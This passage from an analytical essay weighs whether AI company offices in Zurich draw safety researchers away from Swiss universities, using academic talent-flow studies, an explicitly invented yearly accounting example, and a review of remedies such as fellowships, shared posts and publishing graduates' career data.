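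People who promote Switzerland as a business location think the offices bring people to the country and keep them there. Alexandre Meldem of the foundation Deep Tech Nation Switzerland told Swissinfo he would bet that the country has a higher density of large technology companies than anywhere else. His foundation also says that start-ups no longer leave. In the foundation's *Switzerland extends its lead in the technologies reshaping the global economy* (2026), Jean-Philippe Fricker, a co-founder of the chip company Cerebras, says that for the first time "the companies spinning out of ETH and EPFL are staying". AI companies now make up one in four new Swiss deep tech companies (those built on scientific research), more than double their earlier share.

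The best version of this argument, which doesn't need any of those numbers, is that a researcher who would otherwise have moved to California but takes a job in Zurich is still close enough to work with Swiss universities and the government.

But the promoters' numbers are weak evidence for it. They include researchers and start-ups regardless of any connection to safety, and investors who fund such start-ups helped write the report behind the foundation's announcement. Some companies have also left. Auterion, an ETH spin-off that makes drone software, moved to Munich and Arlington, Virginia, though it kept its civil operations in Zurich.

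It is also unclear how much of Zurich's talent is there because of the offices. Greater Zurich Area's *Greater Zurich's Deep Tech Edge* (2025) presents the region's talent as the reason Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple are there. That is probably true, but it means that much of the talent would be in Zurich without them and shouldn't be counted as a gain from the offices.

The third view is that safety researchers do more good inside the companies. It has no obvious advocate in the Swiss debate, but Anthropic has long made a similar argument for its own existence, that if others are going to build powerful AI anyway, some of the leading developers should care about safety. If a researcher on Google's Gemini Safety team finds a better defence against planted instructions, it could reach every Gemini user within months, whereas Edoardo Debenedetti's defence, CaMeL, protects nobody until a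 company decides to use it.

A researcher's move to a company's Zurich office helps safety only if she does safety work there and her managers act on it. Among the Zurich offices, only Google's has advertised jobs that are clearly safety research. The company would otherwise have hired someone else, so her contribution is the difference between her and the next candidate, as it is at ETH. She also cannot give the government an independent opinion on her employer's model, however good she is.

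### A yearly account

These views are easier to compare if they all use the same calculation. One simple version gives the offices' effect on the number of independent safety researchers in Switzerland each year:

change in independent researchers = −N(p1 − p0) + R + A

N is the number of new safety graduates in a year. p1 is the share of them who join companies now that the offices exist, and p0 is the share who would have joined companies without them, in Zurich or elsewhere. R is the number of people who return from companies to independent research. A is the number who enter independent research because of the cluster of companies, such as an experienced researcher who moves to Zurich because her husband works at Google and then takes a post at ETH.

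As an invented example, suppose Switzerland produces ten safety graduates a year and six join companies, five of whom would have done so without the offices. Suppose also that R is 0.3, so one person returns about every three years, and A is 0.5, so the cluster attracts one every two years. The offices then take one extra graduate a year and bring in 0.8 of a researcher. The net effect is −0.2 a year, so Switzerland would lose one independent researcher every five years.

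The result changes quickly with p0. In the table, N, R and A stay the same.

| p1, share joining companies | p0, share who would have joined anyway | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | +0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.2 |

With p1 at 0.6, the loss becomes a gain once p0 passes 0.52. The last two rows show that a high p1 alone doesn't establish a drain. The offices help even when nine in ten graduates join companies, if nearly all of them would have gone anyway, but they do considerable harm when only three in ten join and two of those three would have stayed. NZZ's count of seven in twelve is therefore at best an estimate of p1, for a group that mostly doesn't work on safety.

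p0 also depends on which offices the comparison leaves out. If it leaves out only those that opened after 2024, Google would still be hiring in Zurich, so p0 would be high. If it leaves out Google too, p0 would be lower, but it would be much harder to say what ETH's AI research would look like after twenty years without its largest neighbour.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect. It counts every graduate who doesn't join a company as an independent safety researcher in Switzerland, but some change subject and others go to foreign universities or institutes, as five people from Martin Vechev's ETH group did. If only half of the graduates the offices attract would otherwise have done independent safety research in Switzerland, the loss from hiring falls from 1 to 0.5 and the result in the example becomes +0.3.

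But the formula also gives the offices too much credit for people who return. An R of 0.3 means that one in twenty of the six people who join companies each year eventually comes back. If the five who would have joined without the offices came back at the same rate, 0.25 returns would have happened anyway. The offices account for only the remaining 0.05, and the example then gives −0.45. With both corrections it gives +0.05, which is practically zero.

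Returns to academia also come late. Someone who joined Anthropic's Zurich office in 2025 will probably not take a university post before the end of the decade, so the offices' effect on Swiss research would look worse over their first few years than over their first twenty.

The formula counts only independent researchers, but someone who thinks safety work inside companies is just as valuable could add it. In the original example, the offices take one extra graduate a year and the net loss is 0.2, so the total would turn positive if more than one in five of these extra recruits did safety research at the company. Kaplan or Houlsby could tell us whether that holds for Anthropic's Zurich office, but the job advertisements suggest that most of its recruits work on making Claude more capable.

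Better records alone couldn't settle the argument. Distinguishing a share of 0.6 from a share of 0.5 with the usual statistical confidence takes about 200 graduates from before the offices opened and 200 from after. At ten graduates a year, that means twenty years on each side, and so much else would have changed by then that the comparison would mean little. Evidence about p0 therefore has to come from larger groups elsewhere or from asking the graduates themselves.

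### How many would have left anyway?

Many computer science graduates were leaving universities well before the new offices opened. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026), a working paper that hasn't been peer-reviewed, matches the publications of about 150,000 computer science researchers worldwide with their online career profiles. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of people with doctorates working at universities three years after graduating fell from about 61 percent to 47 percent, while the share at six large technology companies, including Microsoft and Google's parent, rose from 5 to 11 percent.

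A p0 of 0.5 is therefore plausible, though the comparison is rough, because few of these researchers are Swiss, most don't work on safety, and the 53 percent outside universities include people in public laboratories.

The American trend is similar. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked scientific papers to US Census employment records and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. Both trends began long before ChatGPT. If the share of ETH graduates who join companies rose between 2022 and 2027, a before-and-after comparison would attribute to OpenAI and Anthropic a change that was already happening elsewhere. A better test would be whether the share rose faster at ETH than at a good technical university in a city without such offices.

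Safety graduates may be more likely than average to leave. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, used the publication database OpenAlex and found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry. Their model, based on nearly seven million papers, compared researchers about five years into their careers who were among the most cited with researchers ten years in who had average citations. The first group was 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year, a figure Sanders and Schneier cite.

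That figure compares two very different groups and doesn't give the size of either risk. If one veteran in 10,000 moves each year, one young star in 100 does, and if one veteran in 1,000 moves, one young star in ten does. The figure also doesn't show whether a nearby office makes any difference, since a star in a city without one might leave just as readily.

Miserocchi and colleagues came closer to finding a cause. They used data from ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes referees' scores and rejected submissions as well as accepted papers. About 18,000 people submitted there for the first time between 2017 and 2020. Near the cut-off, acceptance is partly luck, so they compared accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar scores, backgrounds and job histories.

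Acceptance at ICLR raised researchers' chance of moving to a top technology company by 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. The effect was strongest for students and postdocs. They also became 10 points more likely to join an ICLR sponsor within three years, which fits the idea that companies recruit where they meet students. But the large companies sponsor ICLR almost every year and would recruit there anyway, so the sponsorship may not have mattered.

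For Swiss safety research, this suggests that success makes people harder to keep. When a doctoral student's jailbreak paper gets into a leading conference, the student becomes more valuable to both ETH and the companies, and the companies can raise their offer faster. However, Miserocchi and colleagues measured the effect of a publication, not of an office, and did not study safety researchers separately.

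### What happens when professors leave?

The yearly account treats N, the number of new safety graduates, as fixed, but N could fall if the people who train them leave. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2022; published in the Journal of Finance in 2024) examines what happened to students after AI professors left North American universities. Gofman and Jin searched LinkedIn and found 211 professors who took industry jobs or founded start-ups between 2004 and 2018, then counted the AI start-ups founded by people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018.

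Graduates founded fewer AI start-ups if their university had lost more tenured professors four to six years before they finished. A typical increase in such departures (one standard deviation) went with nearly 5 percent fewer founders and 20 percent less early funding for their companies. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect. Gofman and Jin suggest that students who had already started could still learn something from the professor, while those who enrolled later could not.

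The researchers tested several other explanations. Start-ups in other areas of information technology didn't decline, so the universities as a whole were probably not in trouble. The universities also kept attracting doctoral students with prestigious AI fellowships, so the best students did not seem to be avoiding them.

Gofman and Jin measured start-ups, a poor proxy for safety research, and their data end before the current boom. Still, their explanation should apply at least as strongly to a small field. If Florian Tramèr left ETH for a company, hardly anyone else there could teach students arriving two years later to attack AI agents at the same level. The formula has no term for a professor's departure, so the damage would show up only years later, through a smaller N.

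Nothing like this seems to have happened in Zurich so far. The researchers who founded the OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft offices came from Google, and the people known to have left the main safety groups were doctoral students and postdocs. But a professor's move would matter much more than a graduate's, so counting graduates could miss the worst damage the offices might do.

### Can people come back, and do they achieve more inside?

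People who join companies publish much less, which makes a return to university harder. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who moved to industry for good wrote 65 percent fewer papers a year than similar people who changed jobs within academia, but obtained 530 percent more patents. Their earnings rose by 63 percent relative to the same group. Miserocchi and colleagues found that five years after the move, people at top companies published about 57 percent less than people who had taken tenure-track posts, the usual route to a permanent professorship. They published 46 percent less on AI.

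*The AI Talent Equation*, an article by SwissCore, the Swiss research community's liaison office in Brussels, partly blames academia's difficulty in keeping AI talent on evaluation systems that focus on publications. It also mentions how hard it is to return after time in the private sector. Someone who spent five years making Gemini safer might be an excellent teacher of AI safety, but she would compete for a professorship against people with twice as many recent papers. R is therefore likely to stay small unless universities change how they hire, which ETH can do without any company's cooperation.

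The evidence on whether researchers achieve more inside companies is mixed. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year worldwide because researchers move to top companies. They also found that those who moved published more high-impact AI papers (the top tenth by citations), though their high-impact work in other areas of computer science declined. Jurowetzki and colleagues, by contrast, found that researchers' work became less novel and had less impact after the move.

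These results may differ partly because the studies use different comparison groups. Researchers also tend to move just after an unusually productive period, when almost anyone's output would fall a little even without a move. Miserocchi and colleagues warn that their estimate of the missing papers is too high if researchers publish more in anticipation of being hired.

Citations are an awkward measure of safety research. If an engineer stops Claude from helping someone build a weapon, the company may never publish the work, and nobody will cite it. A widely cited paper on jailbreaks might have no effect on any product. The studies can show that a researcher who joins a company will probably say less in public, which is a loss for independent research, but they can't show whether her work there makes AI safer.

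### Would any of the proposed remedies work?

One remedy would be more shared posts like the one Marc Pollefeys holds at ETH and Microsoft. Sternlicht (2025) reported in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* that such posts used to be common and that some professors think they have become rarer. They were common in Gofman and Jin's data, where 70 of the 211 professors kept their university posts. Gofman and Jin counted these as departures too, so their main results can't show whether a shared post does less harm than a resignation.

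The value of a shared post also depends on what the professor would otherwise have done. Half a post at ETH keeps half of her time at the university if she would have joined Google full-time, but takes half of it away if she would have stayed at ETH. In the second case, her advice to the government also becomes harder to trust. ETH could reduce this loss of trust by allowing shared posts in AI safety only if the university half of the work is free of company review and the contract's rules on publication are public. Some companies would refuse, but ETH would at least learn what they wanted to control.

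Economists as well as computer scientists favour more public computing power. Akcigit and colleagues suggest that it may matter as much as traditional research subsidies, because few universities can afford the equipment that modern AI needs. Switzerland already has the Alps supercomputer, and *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence*, published by the foreign ministry's About Switzerland, describes a network through which governments and international organisations can also use Swiss computing power. This means more users share the same chips.

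For safety research, I think extra chips would help less than people expect. Much of the Swiss safety groups' work is attacking existing models, which takes far less computing than training them. Researchers who leave to build the largest models would probably leave even with more chips, since Alps is tiny compared with what the companies have. Reserving a few percent of the existing hours for safety experiments, such as a repeat of the poisoning study on Apertus, would probably be enough for now.

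Longer and better-paid fellowships would help more directly. Jurowetzki, Miserocchi and Akcigit and their colleagues all found that young researchers are especially likely to move, and Sanders and Schneier want universities to raise the pay of doctoral students and postdocs. But a university can't tell who would have stayed without the money. Suppose that in the earlier invented example, where four of ten graduates stay, a fellowship of 120,000 francs a year persuades one more. The four who would have stayed anyway will apply too, so ETH pays 600,000 francs a year for one additional researcher, more than Google's whole gift to the ETH AI Center in 2026.

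That may still be worth it, because a fellowship doesn't have to keep people forever. One extra graduate a year who stays for two years means two more independent researchers at any given time, even if each then goes to Anthropic. Two more would be noticeable in groups the size of Tramèr's. The money would go further if ETH offered the fellowships only for safety research, though some applicants would then relabel their projects as safety research.

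Sanders and Schneier would pay for fairer salaries partly by limiting the growth of pay for star professors. This fits their view that science is a team effort, but Gofman and Jin found that students were hurt when tenured professors left and not when untenured ones did. A university that raised stipends by holding down professors' pay might keep a few postdocs and lose the professor they came to work with. Switzerland has few safety professors, so it would do better to find the money elsewhere.

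Sanders and Schneier also argue that universities should compete on intellectual freedom. They cite evidence that companies can fill research jobs that allow publication at salaries about 20 percent lower than comparable jobs that prohibit it. At that rate, someone offered Anthropic's lowest advertised salary in Zurich, 280,000 francs, would accept about 224,000 at a university in exchange for the freedom to publish. A postdoc earns much less, so the people who choose one for that freedom will be those who value it far more than average. They may be the people independent research needs.

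They suggest that universities reward academics for advising governments and maintaining open software when deciding on promotions. This would cost almost nothing. A young researcher in Switzerland who spends three months helping officials understand prompt injection currently risks falling behind a colleague who spent that time writing a paper. Changing the promotion rules could remove that penalty. It could also help people return from companies, if committees gave credit for safety work that never became a paper.

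Publishing career data would be the cheapest remedy, though it wouldn't keep anyone in public research by itself. According to Netzwoche, NZZ found no exact figures on moves to the big technology companies. ETH and EPFL could ask every doctoral graduate in AI who their next employer is, which city they will work in, and whether the job involves safety research, then publish the totals each year. With around ten safety graduates a year, individuals would be easy to identify, so the universities might have to combine several years or publish only broad categories of employer.

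The universities should also collect data on graduates from before 2024, since data that start now would give only p1. Most importantly, they could ask each graduate which other offers she had and what she would have done if no AI company had an office in Zurich. People don't always know what they would have done, and some will say whatever makes them look best. But a graduate who turned down a postdoc at ETH to join Anthropic is much better evidence of a drain than one whose only other offer was from Google in London.
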